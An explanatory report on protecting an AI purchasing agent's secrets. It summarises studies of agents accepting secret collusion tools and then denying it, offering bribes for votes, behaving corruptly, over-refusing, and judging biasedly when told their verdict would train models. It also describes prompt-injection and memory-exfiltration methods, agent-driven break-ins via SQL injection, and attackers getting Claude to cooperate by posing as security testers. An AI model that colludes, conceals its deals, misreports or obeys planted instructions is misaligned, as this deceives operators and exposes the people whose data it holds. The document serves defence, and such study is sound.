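The agents in these cases had an ethical motive, and a human employee might have done the same. But an operator can't assume the scandal is real. A rival could invent a safety defect in the manufacturer's product and pose as an investigator who needs the design file.

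### How close researchers have come to testing bribes

Experiments that offer an agent something in exchange for its operator's secrets are scarce. The closest ones each test part of such a deal.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents in a competitive game two secret tools that would give them an unfair advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused when told in the offer that the advantage was unfair. When the researchers described the tools neutrally, Sonnet 4.5 accepted one of them every time and the other 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted them 58% and 90% of the time. Both models accepted harmless tools, offered the same way, at most 37% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything.

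Spelling out the ethical concerns in the offer could also reduce acceptance. The larger models then accepted at most 16% of the time, though three small models still accepted more than half the time. A supplier won't describe its own offer as a bribe, and might instead call it a discount for openness. The manufacturer should therefore say in the system prompt that trading information about other bidders for a better price is a bribe and would wrong those bidders.

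Some newer models also denied having accepted a secret tool when only their public report was visible. To find out whether its agent made a side deal, an operator should read the messages rather than the agent's summary of them.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, show agents offering such deals. Groups of five agents contributed to a shared fund and elected a manager who could reward or punish the others. When the manager received no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered private deals. When the researchers added a salary, five of the six models, all but GPT-4o, privately offered favors for votes. A supplier's agent with a similar incentive may offer a bribe without instruction from the supplier.

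*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested agents that played government institutions under three systems of authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed severe corruption in 40% of runs under one system and in none under another. Some smaller models behaved badly under every system. These were small simulations, scored by an AI judge, and no outsider offered a bribe. Still, the results suggest that a company can't guard against corruption just by choosing a well-behaved model, because the same model may behave very differently when its powers change.

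### Setting goals and counting the cost of disclosure

Anthropic advises caution about strongly instructing a model to pursue a particular goal. The manufacturer can tell its agent to buy 10,000 parts that meet the specification, by a certain date and within certain rules. The instructions should leave out broad missions, such as making the industry fairer, which would give a supplier something to appeal to. They should also omit phrases such as "at any cost", which make a discount harder to refuse.

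The company can limit what the agent reads just as narrowly. A purchasing agent doesn't need emails about the company's strategy or plans to replace its software. Without them, it is less likely to discover a conflict that a supplier could exploit, though the supplier can still make one up.

A narrow goal doesn't solve the discount problem, because getting a low price is the agent's job. The cost of disclosure also has to count. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small models with a reward that subtracts a penalty for leaks:

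R = U − 0.5L

Here U measures progress on the task, from 0 to 1. L measures how much of the sensitive information the other side could work out from the reply, also from 0 to 1, with more weight on the more damaging facts. During training, another model played the other side and tried to reconstruct the secrets from each reply.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Task score before training | Task score after |
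|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |

Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11% for leakage and GPT-5.5 scored 19%. A prompt about loyalty made little difference to either. Most of the remaining leaks in the trained models happened when the agent steered the conversation away from a question without refusing it, but then supported a legitimate request of its own with a private fact nobody had asked for.

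A reply that completes the task but reveals everything earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after the penalty, while one that reveals nothing but makes only a third of the progress earns 0.33. The reward therefore favors the leak, just as the price-only score favors the $1 discount. An operator with very valuable secrets needs a larger penalty.

A larger penalty could make an agent too cautious to be useful. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that represented one party while another pressed them for information or concessions. Nine failed in fewer than a fifth of runs, but three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused legitimate requests from the party they represented. Loyalty instructions and training both reduced one kind of failure but increased the other, a trade-off that Li and Shi argue is structural.

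Huang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that. On the same benchmark, their training cut Qwen3-4B's rate of refusing legitimate requests from 41.7% to 11.1%, and its leak rate also fell, from 12.0% to 10.2%. Most of the improvement was in usefulness, however, and a leak rate of about 10% is still far too high for an agent that holds competitors' bids.

### Requiring a person to approve disclosures

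Neither instructions nor training can rule out a leak, so a person should approve any release of secrets. Ordinary software has to hold the message until that person approves it, because an agent that has changed sides may not ask for approval.

The purchasing agent can still negotiate over price, quantity and delivery by itself. But when a supplier attaches a request for information to its offer, the agent should pass the offer to an employee without promising anything. The employee can consider things that the agent's score leaves out, such as the manufacturer's duty to keep the other bids confidential. Even a discount of $7 a part, which would more than cover the $60,000 cost, wouldn't release the manufacturer from that duty.

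The approver should see the exact message, the attached files and the recipient's verified identity. An explanation from the agent isn't enough, since the run with Opus 4.5 shows that an agent can steer a sympathetic employee toward disclosure. For the same reason, the approver shouldn't be someone who works with the agent every day.

A second AI model is a poor substitute for this person. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions, using transcripts in which it had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74% of the time when told that the right answer would be used to train models out of such refusals, but 3% of the time when the consequences were reversed. The researchers had chosen causes that Claude models tend to favor, so the error rate may be lower with other judges or causes. But a model that reviews disclosures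 could be swayed by the same appeal that won over the agent.

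## Protecting stored data from break-ins

A person who approves every disclosure can stop the purchasing agent from emailing the bids to a supplier, but can't stop a thief from copying them from the database that holds the agent's records. Most safeguards for databases are decades old, but agents create new kinds of records, including the system prompt, which controls what the agent does.

### What a thief can learn from each store

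| Store | What it holds for the purchasing agent | What a thief learns |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Employees' questions, the agent's replies and its tool calls | What the company is planning, often before anyone writes a formal document |
| Memory | Notes on earlier deals | How far each supplier came down, and what persuaded it |
| Document index | Passages from bids, contracts and the design file | The contents of those documents |
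| System prompts | The agent's standing instructions | How the agent negotiates and what it refuses to do, which helps in planning other attacks |
| Access tokens | Keys to email, file storage and purchasing software | Whatever is in those systems, until the tokens expire |

The document index, which lets an agent search thousands of documents, is easy to overlook. Software builds it by cutting the documents into passages and storing each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The agent can then find the passages closest in meaning to a question. The index usually keeps the text of each passage too, so an intruder who gets into it could read a manufacturer's design even if the original design file is locked away.

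### McKinsey

The most detailed public accounts of break-ins to such stores come from CodeWall, a startup that sells AI agents for testing companies' security. In early 2026 it ran its agent against the leading management consultancies McKinsey, BCG and Bain.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the first attack, on February 28. The target was Lilli, an internal chatbot that McKinsey's consultants use to discuss client work and search the firm's research.

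The agent started with only a web domain name. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Most required a login, but 22 didn't. One of those 22 saved users' searches to a database and was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Lilli's software passed the text of each search separately from the command, as it should, but pasted the names of the data fields into the command itself. The agent saw those names repeated in the database's error messages. It then revised its request 15 times, learning more about the query from each error, until the database returned real records.

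CodeWall says the whole attack took two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing.

By CodeWall's count, the agent could now read 46.5 million unencrypted chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the document index. It also found 728,000 files, many with names that were themselves sensitive. It could read 95 sets of instructions and settings for Lilli's models, and it could also change data. CodeWall told McKinsey on March 1, McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day, and CodeWall published its account on March 9.

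McKinsey confirmed the flaw but told The Stack that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. According to Claw Times, a McKinsey source told the Financial Times that the company stored the underlying files separately. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* likewise mentions access to the names of documents, not their contents. Separate storage would protect the files, but not the passages that CodeWall says it found in the index.

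*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, an outsider's commentary, finds the flaw credible and the scale unproven. CodeWall published no samples of the data and did not clearly distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. McKinsey's statement is about what someone opened, while CodeWall's totals may only describe what was within reach, so both could be true. The commentary also questions whether McKinsey's policy of accepting reports from outside security researchers gave anyone permission to explore a live database. Price told The Stack he thought it did.

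CodeWall has a commercial interest in making the attack sound impressive, because it sells AI hacking agents (SC Media UK, *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*). But an operator assessing its own stores should still count all the data within reach, because a real thief would take whatever they could.

### BCG and Bain

After McKinsey, CodeWall asked its agent which companies were likely to have the same problems, and the agent suggested BCG. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that the agent found public documentation for 372 endpoints. One accepted database commands over the internet without a login, so the agent didn't need a trick like the one it had used on Lilli.

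The endpoint connected to a data warehouse with 3.17 trillion rows, rather than to a chatbot. Most of the data described other companies' workforces, and BCG had licensed it from outside vendors. But CodeWall also found the names of 399 BCG employees matched to the consulting cases they worked on, which a competitor could use to learn where BCG was assigning its staff. The account used by the endpoint could also alter data, so an intruder could have corrupted the figures that BCG uses to advise clients.

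BCG fixed the flaw within 48 hours of CodeWall's first message. BCG commented on drafts of the post but declined to provide a statement for it. Its *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* forbid testers to access any third party's data and withhold legal protection from those who do. The licensed data may fall under that ban, so it is again unclear whether CodeWall had permission.

The Bain case is the closest of the three to commercial espionage. The target was Pyxis, a tool that part of Bain's private equity practice uses to assess companies, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*. Pyxis includes a chatbot that answers questions about billions of consumer purchases.

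CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* says the agent got in within 18 minutes. It found a working username and password in code that the Pyxis website sent to every visitor's browser. After logging in, it found an endpoint that ran database commands and returned the results in error messages. The account that ran those commands could read and change 11 databases.

These held 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, some with employees of Bain's clients. Several food companies had asked about one another. One asked how many customers a company had lost to a competitor. A rival that read such questions would learn what its competitor was worried about, even without seeing the answers.

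The platform's activity log also contained 36,869 login tokens, each stored next to an employee's email address and valid for 365 days. Anyone who copied them could have impersonated those employees without a password. The agent found a way to create new accounts, which an intruder could have kept using after Bain changed the exposed password.

Bain replaced the password within a day of CodeWall's report and fixed the other flaws a day later. It disputed how CodeWall described the platform and the size of the problem, according to *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, which summarizes a Financial Times report.

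The flaws were ordinary. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, told The Stack that McKinsey's flaws were classic software failures that "just happened to reach an AI system". But Price said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed them for more than two years.

### When an intruder can edit the system prompt

Rai was more concerned about the writable prompts. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats, so an intruder could have rewritten them with a single command. CodeWall doesn't report changing any.

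An intruder who edits the system prompt doesn't have to fool the model, as a planted email must by passing off a supplier's words as the operator's, because the model is supposed to follow its system prompt. Training the model to ignore planted text therefore doesn't help, and neither does filtering incoming email, since the edit doesn't arrive that way. One edit affects every user and every session, and it remains after the company has fixed the flaw that let the intruder in.

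If the supplier could edit the purchasing agent's prompt, it could add an instruction to send a summary of each round of bids to an outside address. It would then receive a summary of every future round without breaking in again. If the supplier's strength was fast delivery, it could instead tell the agent to give delivery speed more weight. That edit would be less obvious, because the agent's emails would look normal and its choices would seem reasonable.

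Taking the price ceiling out of the prompt doesn't remove this danger if the program that checks offers reads the ceiling from the same database. The supplier could raise the ceiling from $95 to $105 a part. On an order of 10,000 parts, the manufacturer could then pay up to $100,000 more than its intended limit.

CodeWall claims that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* calls this too absolute, because some companies' databases record every change. An operator that didn't turn on this kind of logging before the break-in may have nothing to examine afterward.

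### Criminals and states that use agents

CodeWall was demonstrating its product, but others have used agents for actual theft. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Only a handful of the attempts succeeded.

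Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made a few key decisions in each operation, such as whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They got Claude to cooperate by telling it they worked for a security firm and were doing legitimate tests. They also had to check its results, because some of the passwords it reported finding didn't work. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders can't easily verify its account.

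In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency announced the country's first reported personal data breach by an AI agent. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent scanned ordinary files, found a way to log in, and then looked for flaws that let it change personal data and open invoices. The agency called the agent an "instrument", which suggests that a person directed it, unlike the test agents that have escaped from AI developers. The agency had not yet investigated in detail and didn't say how much the person did.

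Criminal campaigns have involved many more victims. In June 2026, Fadilpašić's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reported that a beginner had breached 14 companies. Straiker's *CARLIY0S* describes a group that used several AI models to attack Latin American banks. Cost figures are available for three campaigns from that autumn.

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the first from files on the attacker's server. The agents stole at least 600,000 credit card records and gained some access to other companies' systems, including those of a large industrial supplies distributor. In one case an agent's cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data. Sela describes the agents as working almost entirely unattended. *One Operator, 1,951 Prompts, 600,000 Card Records* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that one person sent 1,951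 prompts in five days. If those prompts cover the same 105 attacks that Sela counted, the operator sent about 19 for each.

The second campaign was broader. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) carries a Reuters report on research by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who watched a hacker's agents at work. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. In one, they found no weakness in a company's main website, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel open to the internet, and worked for hours until they could run commands on its server.

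The third campaign targeted payment companies. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reports the theft of 737,793 card numbers, and ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) gives the costs.

| Campaign in 2026 | Targets | Successful break-ins | Reported AI cost | Approximate cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailers, September 10–15 (Sela) | 105 | At least 27 | $25 a target | $97 |
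| Company websites, from September 25 (Claims Journal) | More than 1,200 | More than 100 | $5,000 in all | $50 |
| Payment companies, November 17–25 (ThreatRoundup) | 26 | 3 that lost card data | $3 a target | $26 |

The last column is the total AI cost divided by the number of successes. It excludes the cost of servers and the hacker's time. The $3 figure may also exclude part of the AI cost, since the attacker used two sets of agents.

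A break-in described as "successful" may also expose less data than the word suggests. In the second campaign, Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The tractor maker Deere told Reuters it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information.

Even so, the costs are low enough that attackers with little money can now attempt break-ins. The second campaign spent about $4 per target and succeeded about 8% of the time, which works out to about $50 per successful break-in. RAND's lowest grade of attacker has about $1,000 to spend, enough for about 20 of these. An attacker with no fear of punishment would profit on average from targeting any store worth more than $50 to it. The manufacturer's notes on past deals are worth far more than that to a supplier.

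Nobody has shown that a commercial rival was behind any of these attacks. The criminals mostly wanted card numbers, and GTG-1002 appears to have worked for a state. But the agents that looked for card numbers could look for bids instead, and a supplier could run them itself or hire someone who does.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

A thief can also reach a company's records through a vendor. Drift, a chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on other companies' websites. To save details of those conversations, it held access tokens for its customers' accounts with services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

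In August 2025 thieves used Drift's tokens to copy data from those accounts over about ten days. Google's security researchers knew of more than 700 organizations that the theft might have affected, including the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. Salesloft's investigation found that the thieves had entered its account on the code-hosting service GitHub months earlier, then reached Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens there, so they didn't need to manipulate the chat agent.

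Salesforce treated the requests as legitimate because the tokens were genuine, so strong passwords and multifactor authentication didn't protect Drift's customers.

The thieves then searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, some of which customers had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. The manufacturer's security therefore also depends on every vendor that holds a token to its systems, and on what its employees have typed into old messages.

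### Getting an agent to hand over its memory

Many services protect agents' memory by giving each user a separate store that other users can't search. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this separation, in which the attacker is the developer of an outside tool that the agent uses, such as a delivery tracker. The agent can read its own user's memory, and it often includes remembered details when it calls a tool.

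The attack exploits memory software that automatically looks up stored records on the same subject as any new text and adds them to the context. The first time the agent calls the tool, the tool returns an instruction to include those records in later calls. Each later reply from the tool mentions a new subject, so the software adds new records, and the agent sends them to the tool. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the tool plants a note that restarts the process later.

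Earlier methods put the instruction and the new subject in the same reply. The software then searched for material related to both, so the repeated instruction kept bringing up the same records. Sending the instruction only once avoids this.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on a memory of 200 records. An agent running on GPT-5-mini leaked 80% of the records over 200 requests that involved the tool, compared with 30% for the best of three earlier methods. When users triggered the tool only 20 times, the attack still recovered 47%, because the planted notes kept restarting it.

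Filtering and summarizing records before adding them to the context reduced the leak from 80% to 55%. The attack also recovered less of the memory when the software fetched fewer records at a time, about 60% with two records compared with 90.5% with six. An operator may also notice that something is wrong, since the agent answered only 61.5% of users' requests properly during the main test.

The researchers built these test agents on older models, and newer models resist planted instructions better. But the experiment shows that giving each user a separate memory doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because the agent itself must be able to read the records.

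### Safeguards, in order

The manufacturer should start by requiring a login at every endpoint, including any built only for its own staff. This would have stopped CodeWall's agent at the endpoints it used at McKinsey and BCG. The manufacturer should also search for its endpoints from outside, as an attacker would, because an internal list may leave out forgotten ones.

A login requirement wouldn't have been enough at Bain, where the agent had a valid password. The manufacturer also needs to check for passwords in the code it sends to browsers and make sure no public endpoint runs database commands written by the caller. Each endpoint should be able to access only the data it needs. One that only saves searches doesn't need to read chats, so a flaw in it shouldn't expose them.

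System prompts belong in a separate store that the agent's ordinary software can read but not change. An employee should approve each new version. The manufacturer can then compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved text that changes if anyone alters even one character. Before each session, software computes the hash again and compares it with the approved one, which it keeps where the database account can't reach it. If the two differ, the agent doesn't start. At McKinsey, this setup would have prevented an intruder from changing Lilli's instructions through the chat database. The price ceiling and the list of approved suppliers need the same protection.

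Next, the manufacturer should keep different customers' or suppliers' records apart, with a separate database account for each. At Bain, one account gave access to 11 databases, and the intruder could read conversations from several competing clients. With separate accounts, a flaw in one client's service would have exposed only that client's records. The purchasing agent could use a separate account for each supplier's bid and open only the one it needs. SharkNinja said that the site its hacker entered held only product support information, which suggests how much separation can help.

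Encryption comes after separation because its protection depends on who holds the keys. Many companies encrypt the disks their databases run on. That protects the data if someone steals a disk, but the database still decrypts records for anyone who can query it, so it wouldn't have stopped CodeWall's agent. McKinsey would have had to encrypt each of the 46.5 million chat messages before storing it and keep the key in another system, so that the agent could copy only unreadable text. A document index is harder to protect this way because the search software has to work with its contents, so the manufacturer should leave the design file out of the index.

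Deleting records early limits what an intruder can take, even one who gets past every other safeguard. McKinsey's staff sent Lilli about 500,000 prompts a month. If each received one reply, a 30-day limit would have left about 1 million messages in the database, or 2% of the 46.5 million. Early deletion would also have removed some of the old passwords that the Drift thieves found in support requests. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a company that left more than 4 terabytes of customer data open to the internet. The company had made the exposure worse by logging every interaction.

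Deleting data early conflicts with keeping logs as a deterrent and as evidence. The manufacturer can keep a smaller record for longer, showing which files the agent opened, what it sent and to whom. The manufacturer should store that record in a separate system that the agent can add to but not read or edit. It can delete full chats and notes when the deal is done, unless a dispute or the law requires it to keep them.

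Finally, the agent should never handle access tokens. To send an email, it can pass the request to a separate program, which adds the token and sends the message. The token then won't appear in the agent's context, memory or chat log, so a thief who copies them can't use it later. An outsider who controls the agent can still misuse the email account through that program, so the limits on each token matter too. The program must also keep tokens out of its own logs, because logging them exposed 36,869 tokens at Bain. This safeguard wouldn't have helped Drift's customers, because the thieves took the tokens from the vendor's systems. Before giving a vendor a token, the manufacturer should ask where the vendor will store it and how quickly either company can cancel it.

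## Designing the system so that a turned agent cannot leak

Encryption and separate accounts protect stored data from thieves, but the purchasing agent has to read some of that data to do its job, and a supplier's text will sometimes fool it. The manufacturer should build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can't send secrets to the wrong people.

### Three abilities to keep apart

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three. The third is easy to overlook. EchoLeak, for example, used an image to send data out. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route data could leave by, but a company that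 combines tools from several vendors has to do this itself.

The purchasing agent has all three abilities. It holds the bids, reads suppliers' emails and answers them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
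- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work unsupervised, and Meta's usual form of supervision is a person's approval. The manufacturer can't remove the first property, because the agent has to read suppliers' emails. It can remove the second for some of the work by having an agent without access to the bids talk to suppliers. For the rest, it can restrict the third by having a person approve outgoing messages.

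An agent may also switch between combinations of capabilities during a session. It could search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. The switch must be one-way, because planted text from the web may still be in the agent's context.

The main difference is that Meta's rule also covers changes an agent can make, such as deleting a file or placing an order, while Willison's covers only theft. Willison praised this addition in his newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but soon found a fault in it. In an online discussion of the newsletter, he explained that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the power to change things as "safe". An agent that knows no secrets but can place orders could still be tricked into buying from the wrong supplier. Meta warns that its rule doesn't replace least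 privilege, and that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

Both rules are also too coarse for the purchasing agent. They treat all private data alike, but the agent is allowed to discuss a supplier's own bid with that supplier. Software that tracks each piece of data separately can permit this and still stop the agent from revealing the other four bids.

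### Following data after the agent opens it

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to keep a program that must read a customer's data from passing that data to anyone else. He called this the confinement problem. Such a program could save the data for the program's owner to collect, or hide it in a legitimate output such as the customer's bill. It could also leak the data through something not meant to carry information, such as how heavily it loads the computer.

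Information-flow control, which grew out of this kind of work, labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and uses ordinary software to enforce where data with each label may go. Unlike a permission check, which only decides whether an agent may open the bid file, it also tracks what the agent does with the contents.

The basic ideas come from two security models developed in the 1970s. The Bell-LaPadula model, which *SPA* (2026) applies to agents, keeps secret data from reaching anyone without permission to see it. The Biba model keeps untrusted data, such as a planted instruction, from influencing trusted processes.

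Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give exact rules for combining labels. A secrecy label can list everyone who may read a piece of data. If the agent derives z from x and y, only people who may read both sources may read the result:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For trust, the result counts as trusted only if every source does. Derived data is therefore as secret as its most secret source and as untrusted as its least trusted one. Before the agent sends a message, software checks that every recipient may read it:

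recipients ⊆ readers(message)

A second check covers actions with consequences, such as payments. The decision to act, and any details that matter, must come only from trusted sources.

These rules quickly become too strict for an ordinary agent. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the software has to assume that all of them did. Once the agent has read an email from one supplier and a bid from another, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and neither supplier may read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. The designs below avoid this by controlling what each model reads.

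### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A planning model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A reading model processes that text but has no tools. When the reading model summarizes an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as "summary 1". The planning model can have the software display "summary 1" to the user without seeing its contents.

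A planted instruction then can't make the planner call a new tool, but it can still corrupt the data the planner passes along. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write to the notes can make the reader return a different address, and the planner will send the document there.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, was designed to fix this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

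1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. Special software runs the program one step at a time, calling the reader whenever the program needs something from outside text.
3. The software records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the company's rules. If Bob's address came from an untrusted file and isn't on a list of known addresses, the software stops and asks the user.

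If the rules and labels are right, planted text can't add steps to the program or send data to a forbidden recipient. This guarantee also depends on the user's request, the planner and the tools being trustworthy. It fails if an employee pastes a supplier's text into the request or an intruder edits the system prompt.

DeepMind tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to analyze how information will flow through a program.

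CaMeL also helps protect privacy. The planner never receives the bids, so neither does the company that hosts it. The reader's job is easier, so the manufacturer could use a smaller model as the reader and run it on its own computers.

### Letting the planner look at some of the data

A fixed program works poorly when the next step depends on the contents of an email. FIDES, Microsoft's design described by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if showing it would make the context more secret or less trusted. The planner can still open a hidden result, but the whole context then takes on that result's label, and the software may block later actions.

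The planner can also ask the reader a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain a new instruction, so the operator's rules can allow the planner to act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without any defense, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES with its checks switched off reduced this to 21, and turning the checks on reduced it to zero. The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work:

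| Tasks | Completed with no defense | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Some of these failures were intended, because several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up the names of hidden results. With o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

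The absence of successful attacks in these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks were fixed in advance. When *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL and a newer design on 105 AgentDojo attacks, every model resisted all of them even when the rules were not enforced. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore little evidence that a product's checks work. An operator should examine what the checks do if an attacker fully controls the model.

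### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

A company may not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that give up some flexibility for security. All follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table applies the six designs to purchasing.

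| Design | How the manufacturer could use it | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions, such as "send order status", and never sees the results | Make it pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it opens a supplier's email | Change the content of the reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each quotation and returns only a price, then ordinary software compares the prices | Falsify the price from that quotation |
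| Dual model | The planner handles emails only by name, while a reader without tools processes the text | Corrupt the information that the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The agent turns a supplier's question into a database search, then deletes the question before it writes the answer | Influence which search it runs |

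Map-reduce works well for comparing bids. A hostile quotation can't affect how the agent reads the other four, because no model reads two quotations at once. It requires one model call per quotation, plus the work of defining the answer format.

The format has to be strict, so a price field, for example, should accept only a number. In one of the paper's case studies, the suggested design lets a reader pass on names of up to 30 characters from outside documentation. Willison pointed out in his 2025 review of the six patterns that an attacker might fit a harmful command into a name that short.

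### Tracing a request for the other bids

Suppose the manufacturer uses a planner and a reader with labels. M stands for the manufacturer, and A to E for the five suppliers. The agent can't access the price ceiling or the design file for this task.

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | M | Yes |
| Part specification | M, A, B, C, D, E | Yes |
| Email and bid from A | M, A | No |
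| Bid from B | M, B | No |
| Bid from C | M, C | No |
| Bid from D | M, D | No |
| Bid from E | M, E | No |

An employee asks the agent to compare the bids and answer A's latest email. The planner sees only this request. It writes a program that fetches the email and all five bids, has the reader draft a reply, and sends the reply to A's address in the manufacturer's supplier list.

A's email contains a sentence telling the agent to include the other bids. The reader obeys, and its draft lists all four prices. The software then works out who may read the draft by combining the labels of everything the reader saw:

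{M, A} ∩ {M, B} ∩ {M, C} ∩ {M, D} ∩ {M, E} = {M}

The draft is also untrusted, because the email and bids are. When the program tries to send it, the software checks whether the recipient is among the permitted readers:

{A} ⊆ {M}

This is false, so the software doesn't send the email. It doesn't check the draft for prices, so the supplier would gain nothing by having the reader translate the bids into Chinese or disguise them as part numbers, tricks that can defeat a filter on outgoing text.

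The same check would also block a harmless reply, such as "We will answer on Friday", because the reader had seen the other bids when it wrote it. The planner can avoid this by splitting the work. One call to the reader compares the bids and reports only to the employee. Another drafts the reply from A's email and the part specification:

{M, A} ∩ {M, A, B, C, D, E} = {M, A}

A is now allowed to read the email, so it can go out. If A's planted sentence fools this second reader, the reader has no other bids to reveal.

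The exact wording of the rule matters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES. Its rule allows a message to go out if the decision to send it came from a trusted source or if its recipients may read the data. The first condition lets users share secrets on purpose. But in this example, the employee did decide to email A and never meant to share the bids. Unless the rule also requires the body of the message to be trusted, the four prices go out. The manufacturer should check the recipients of every message to a supplier and let a person decide on exceptions.

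### When a false figure changes the purchase

A supplier that can't get the bids may still influence the order. Suppose A quotes $91 a part and the best competing bid is $88. A hides an instruction in its quotation that makes the reader report $84. The planner selects A, and the purchase order refers to A's quotation, which still lists $91. The manufacturer pays $3 more per part than it needed to, or $30,000 more on 10,000 parts.

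No secret has left the company, so the check on recipients has nothing to block. Requiring trusted data for the purchase would stop the attack, but it would also stop every purchase, since all prices come from suppliers.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) proposes a way to use untrusted data safely. Before the agent acts on an untrusted value, a separate component uses trusted sources to work out what the value should be, without seeing the untrusted one. Ordinary software then compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value of its choosing accepted.

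If suppliers submit their binding prices in a fixed format, ordinary software can compare the reader's figure with the submitted price. The manufacturer could check claims about quality against its own inspection records.

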